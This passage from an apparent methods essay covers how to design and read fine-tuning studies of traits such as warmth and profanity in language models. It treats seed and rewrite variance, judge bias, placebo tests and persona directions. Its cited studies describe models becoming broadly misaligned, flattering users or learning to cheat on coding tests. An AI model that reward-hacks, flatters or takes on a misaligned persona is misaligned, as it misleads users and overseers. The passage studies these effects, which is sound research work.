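With so few runs, the estimate of the spread is rough, so the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 1.96. That is about 4.5 points, so a four-point loss of accuracy would be compatible with no effect.

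Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs per arm needed to detect a difference Δ nine times out of ten, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds:

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Detecting the study's largest effect, 6.3 points, would have required about 11 runs per arm, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have required about 40. A study with a standard deviation of 2 points and a true effect of 4 points would need about six. These figures depend on the standard deviation, σ, which is hard to estimate precisely. With the study's three runs, the 95% interval for σ is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

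Some behaviors vary much less between seeds. The same three Greek models always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. An effect may also keep the same direction when its size varies. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that identical fine-tuning could give a small Llama model a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, but it raised harmfulness in every case. Detecting an effect as large as the 57.5 points from changing the stated purpose of insecure code doesn't take dozens of runs.

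Researchers can also test a difference without assuming anything about how scores are distributed. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models to cheat on coding tests. Four runs started from a model that had first read documents presenting such cheating as acceptable, and five from a model that had not. The first four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and the other five scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five, and only the actual division gives a difference this large, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. With three runs per arm, there are only 20 divisions. Even if every run in one arm outscores every run in the other, swapping the arms gives an equally large difference, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10.

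#### Repeating the rewrite

As noted earlier, new seeds alone leave out the chance variation between rewrites. If a researcher makes r separate rewrites per arm and trains s models on each, the standard error becomes

√(2 × (σ²(rewrite)/r + σ²(seed)/(r × s)))

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points between seeds and 1.5 between rewrites.

| Design | Models per arm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
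| One rewrite, three seeds | 3 | 2.7 points |
| One rewrite, 100 seeds | 100 | 2.1 points |
| Three rewrites, one seed each | 3 | 2.0 points |

Under these assumptions, three models trained on three different rewrites are slightly more informative than 100 models trained on a single rewrite. Each extra rewrite of a fine-tuning set usually takes little compute, so this design needs little more than training three seeds on one rewrite. To produce different rewrites, the rewriter needs random sampling or a differently worded instruction each time.

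The value of 1.5 is invented, because trait studies rarely report how much repeated rewrites vary. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) ran a related check, drawing five training sets from one pool of synthetic documents and training a model on each. This measures variation from choosing different documents, but not from writing them again.

### When the test reacts to the trait

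More runs don't correct a biased test, because every run repeats the bias. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned 12 models that all seemed to lose common sense, by about 3 points. When they asked the same questions in a more constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. They also used a judge model to grade grammar, and it rejected correct Greek because a software bug had put a stray marker in front of one model's answers. Fixing the bug turned an apparent loss in grammar into a gain.

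Swearing had a similar effect on the judge in the profanity experiment. When a judge reacts to the trait like this, the difference in scores between arms has two parts:

measured difference = difference in behavior + judge's reaction to the trait

A researcher can estimate how much the trait itself changes the judge's scores by adding it to the neutral model's answers, without changing their content, and having the judge score both versions. Suppose the neutral answers score 80 for alignment and fall to 74 once swearing is added, while the profane model's own answers score 70. The judge's reaction to swearing would then account for six of the ten points between the two models. This assumes that the added swearing affects the judge's scores as much as the profane model's own swearing does. It also assumes that adding the swearing didn't change the content, which people can check much more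 easily for a few hundred test answers than for a whole training corpus.

### Is a bundle of changes a valid treatment?

A reliable difference between arms doesn't show that the trait caused it, because rewriting text to sound warmer changes several things at once. A different rewriter would combine those changes differently.

"Does warmth make a model less accurate?" is a vague question, because a stock compliment, validation of the user's feelings and a few contractions all make an answer warmer and could have different effects. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán described the same kind of problem in 2016 by asking whether drinking water kills. The answer depends on the water, since a mouthful from the Broad Street pump during London's cholera outbreak could kill, unlike one from a clean tap. Hernán advised specifying a treatment "until no meaningful vagueness remains".

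Some epidemiologists consider this standard too strict. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that it would stop researchers from calling obesity a cause of death, because exercise and liposuction both reduce weight but may affect mortality differently. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* describes a rival framework in which causes exist independently of any method of changing them, and a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it. Warmth could be a cause in this sense, but a researcher who rewrites a corpus still has to choose how to make it warmer, and the result depends on that choice.

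According to *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, an intervention must be clearly described but need not be feasible. No rewriter can add warmth to a text without changing anything else, but that doesn't by itself rule out causal claims about warmth. The harder problem is that nobody can say exactly what a text with only its warmth changed would look like, because warmth is partly a matter of what the text asserts.

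A researcher can avoid the problem by treating the whole bundle as the treatment. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of surgery by several surgeons of different skill. A patient who can't choose the surgeon wants to know the average effect of surgery across all of them, and this effect is well defined:

E[Y(a, K(a))] − E[Y(a*, K(a*))]

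Here a is surgery, a* is the alternative treatment, K(a) is the version of treatment a that each patient would receive, and Y is the outcome. In a warmth study, a would be the instruction to be warm, and K(a) would be the way the rewriter makes each answer warm. A company that plans to prepare its training data with the same rewriter and instruction needs to know this effect, but not which part of the rewriting is responsible for it.

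However, the average depends on the mix of versions. Suppose that validation lowers accuracy by eight points when every answer contains it, that friendly wording has no effect, and that the loss is proportional to the share of answers that validate the user. A rewriter that adds validation to half its answers would produce a four-point loss, while one that adds it to a tenth would produce a 0.8-point loss. Both results would be correct, but neither would be a good prediction of the other. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* similarly notes that the effect of breastfeeding in a new setting may be hard to predict, because breastfeeding can be exclusive or supplemented and can last for different lengths of time.

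### Traits that suggest other traits

A rewrite that changes only the intended words can still change what a reader assumes about other things. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) examines surveys that describe a country developing nuclear weapons and ask whether to attack it. Some respondents read that the country is "a democracy" and others that it is "not a democracy." The label also changes where people think the country is, since democracies are more common in Europe. Lower support for attacking a democracy might therefore reflect its presumed location.

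To isolate the effect of democracy, the survey has to meet a condition that Dafoe and colleagues call information equivalence:

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every respondent

Assigning versions of a description at random doesn't guarantee that respondents who read different versions will believe the same things about the scenario's background features. When the versions differ in a country's type of government, for example, respondents may also infer different things about the rest of the country. Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which ask respondents about background features that the type of government can't have changed, such as the continent the country is on.

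Similarly, a model trained on profanity may pick up the hostility it associates with people who swear. Checking the rewrites for content drift wouldn't catch this, because the text contains no claim that its author is hostile. A researcher could adapt the placebo test by showing the untrained model both versions of each answer and asking it to guess the author's expertise, honesty and mood.

Dafoe and colleagues also tested three remedies. Asking respondents to think about the scenario in the abstract didn't work. Stating background details, such as the country's alliances, balanced beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not others. Describing a scenario in which chance had decided whether the country became a democracy tended to balance all background beliefs, though it raised other issues. In a training study, a system prompt in both arms could state that a coin toss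 decided whether each answer would contain swearing. That resembles the prompts that Tan and colleagues used to limit the spread of bad behavior, but nobody seems to have tried it as a control in a study of a trait.

Whether to remove these associations depends on the question the experiment is meant to answer. Becoming a democracy doesn't move a country to Europe, so in the survey the change in presumed location is an error. But if swearing leads a model to adopt a hostile character, the hostility is a real consequence of training on profanity. A developer testing whether profane data is safe should count that hostility as part of the effect, while a researcher studying whether swear words do harm apart from their associations should try to remove it.

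### Two routes from style to behavior

A trait could change a model's behavior in two ways. The model might adopt a different character, or it might stay much the same but start its answers differently and then continue in keeping with what it has written. For example, a correction would fit poorly after an opening like "You're so right to trust your instincts!"

The informal replication of the warmth study suggested both explanations. In it, GPT-4o did worse with deluded users when a system prompt told it to add compliments than when it had been fine-tuned on answers with a compliment in front. The rest of each answer in the fine-tuning data was unchanged, so the model could learn to give a compliment and then carry on as usual. A prompted model also writes the rest of its answer after its own compliment, but it hasn't been trained to ignore that compliment. This suggests that a model's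 own words can steer it, although the system prompt may also have affected the whole answer directly.

Researchers can separate the routes by writing the first sentence of the answer themselves and letting the model continue. The accuracy figures in this example are invented:

| | Plain opening supplied | Warm opening supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on neutral text | 74% | 72% |
| Model trained on warm text | 71% | 68% |

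The full gap is six points, from 74% to 68%. Three points remain when both models start with the plain opening, so they come from some lasting change in the model, such as a new character. A warm opening lowers the neutral model's score by two points, which is the effect of steering. The same opening lowers the warm model's score by three points, and that extra point accounts for the rest of the gap.

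The supplied openings must not make claims or agree with the user, or the test will measure the effects of those claims or that agreement instead. A warm model may also return to its usual style in the second sentence, so a plain opening removes only part of the friendly wording's influence on the answer. Asking the model to answer first and then explain removes more of it. If the warm model still makes extra mistakes when its answer comes before any friendly words, those words can't be the cause.

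Another approach is to intervene inside the model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Since the answers were identical, the differences in the model's activations reflected the speaker described in the prompt. About 82% of the set of directions derived from these differences lay outside a matching set for writing style, so the model represents character and style mostly separately.

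Nadaf then removed the persona directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the model without fine-tuning it produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. That model had never learned a new style, so this is good evidence that a change of character is enough to cause broad misbehavior. The removal experiment is weaker evidence because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior in the training data. The directions came from a contrast between reckless and careful speakers, so they may have little to do with warmth.

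### Will other models react the same way?

Nadaf's experiments also show that a result from one model may not hold in another. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 was far less misaligned if the requests gave an educational reason for the code than if they were plain. In the Qwen model, the first training step on the same code pushed harder toward misaligned answers with plain requests than with educational ones, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both produced. After full training, the judge rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers misaligned with plain requests and 4.5% to 8.0% with educational ones. The stated purpose therefore had a detectable effect inside the model, but the expected difference in behavior was missing and, if anything, reversed.

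A control that is harmless in most models can also increase misaligned behavior in one of them. Among the 104 good-answer controls of Domingues and colleagues, misaligned behavior rose by 0.275 on their scale in Ministral 3 14B trained on secure code, and by no more than 0.090 in any other control. Someone who had studied only that model might have concluded that harmless code causes misalignment.

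Other findings are more encouraging. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models from several families on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, such as medicine. They then compared how often each model showed the trait on that subject and on others, such as home repairs. Across models and training settings, the two rates approximately followed one line for each pair of subjects:

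Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe repair advice about 31% of the time. A model that gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe repair advice about 54% of the time.

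Mukherjee and colleagues also used the lines to predict the behavior of a model they had left out of the fit. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo was one exception when the training subject was extreme sports and the new subject was medicine. Its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, but changing which layers they trained could alter the line's slope. For example, the slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

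These results can be used to predict how far a trait spreads once a model has learned it, but not how strongly a new model will learn it or whether one trait will cause another, as when training a model to be warm leads to factual errors. Researchers could look for a similar linear relationship between warmth and errors across many models. The warmth study gives some reason to doubt they would find one, because the increase in errors on plain questions varied so much between models, though part of that variation may come from differences in how warm the models became.

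Most of these models are also small by current standards. A more capable model might better distinguish the tone of its training text from the character of the author, or it might learn the association between them more readily. Testing several sizes from one model family would show whether an effect grows or shrinks with size, but extending the trend to a much larger model would still be a guess.

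### Later training and dilution

Developers rarely deploy a model straight after fine-tuning it on one small set of answers. They mix many kinds of data and usually continue with reinforcement learning, which can weaken an effect or change its direction.

Jose and Stastny's experiment shows how misleading a test before reinforcement learning can be. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating on coding tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They wanted to stop the model from becoming broadly misaligned if it later learned to cheat. Before reinforcement learning, the documents seemed to have worked, since the model defended their message even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that were not trained on the documents.

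In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents that linked cheating to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right. Before training on them, the model did not strongly associate the two. This time, later training on cheating made the model more consequentialist, as the documents implied it would. They conclude that such documents can form new associations more easily than they can override old ones, at least for one model and about 200 million tokens of documents. They also cite OpenAI research in which the benefits of training on documents about alignment often disappeared after further training.

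The evidence is inconsistent on whether mixing the trait into a larger body of data weakens its effect. The documents about cheating made the model somewhat misaligned in one test even before reinforcement learning, and diluting them with ordinary text didn't reduce the misalignment. According to Jose and Stastny, earlier work with a different set of documents avoided such an initial effect only when 99% of the documents were about something else. In the goblin experiment, a small share of the training data was enough to change the model's style.

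Researchers can test dilution by varying the share of warm answers in the training mixture, for example 100%, 30%, 10% and 3%, and comparing each mixture with one that contains neutral rewrites of the same answers. They can then give both models in each pair the same later training before measuring their behavior. If the warm model still makes more errors, the effect is more likely to matter in practice. To support the strongest claim in the table, a developer would have to train two versions of an assistant through its whole normal process, changing only the rewritten answers, and randomly assign real users to the two versions.
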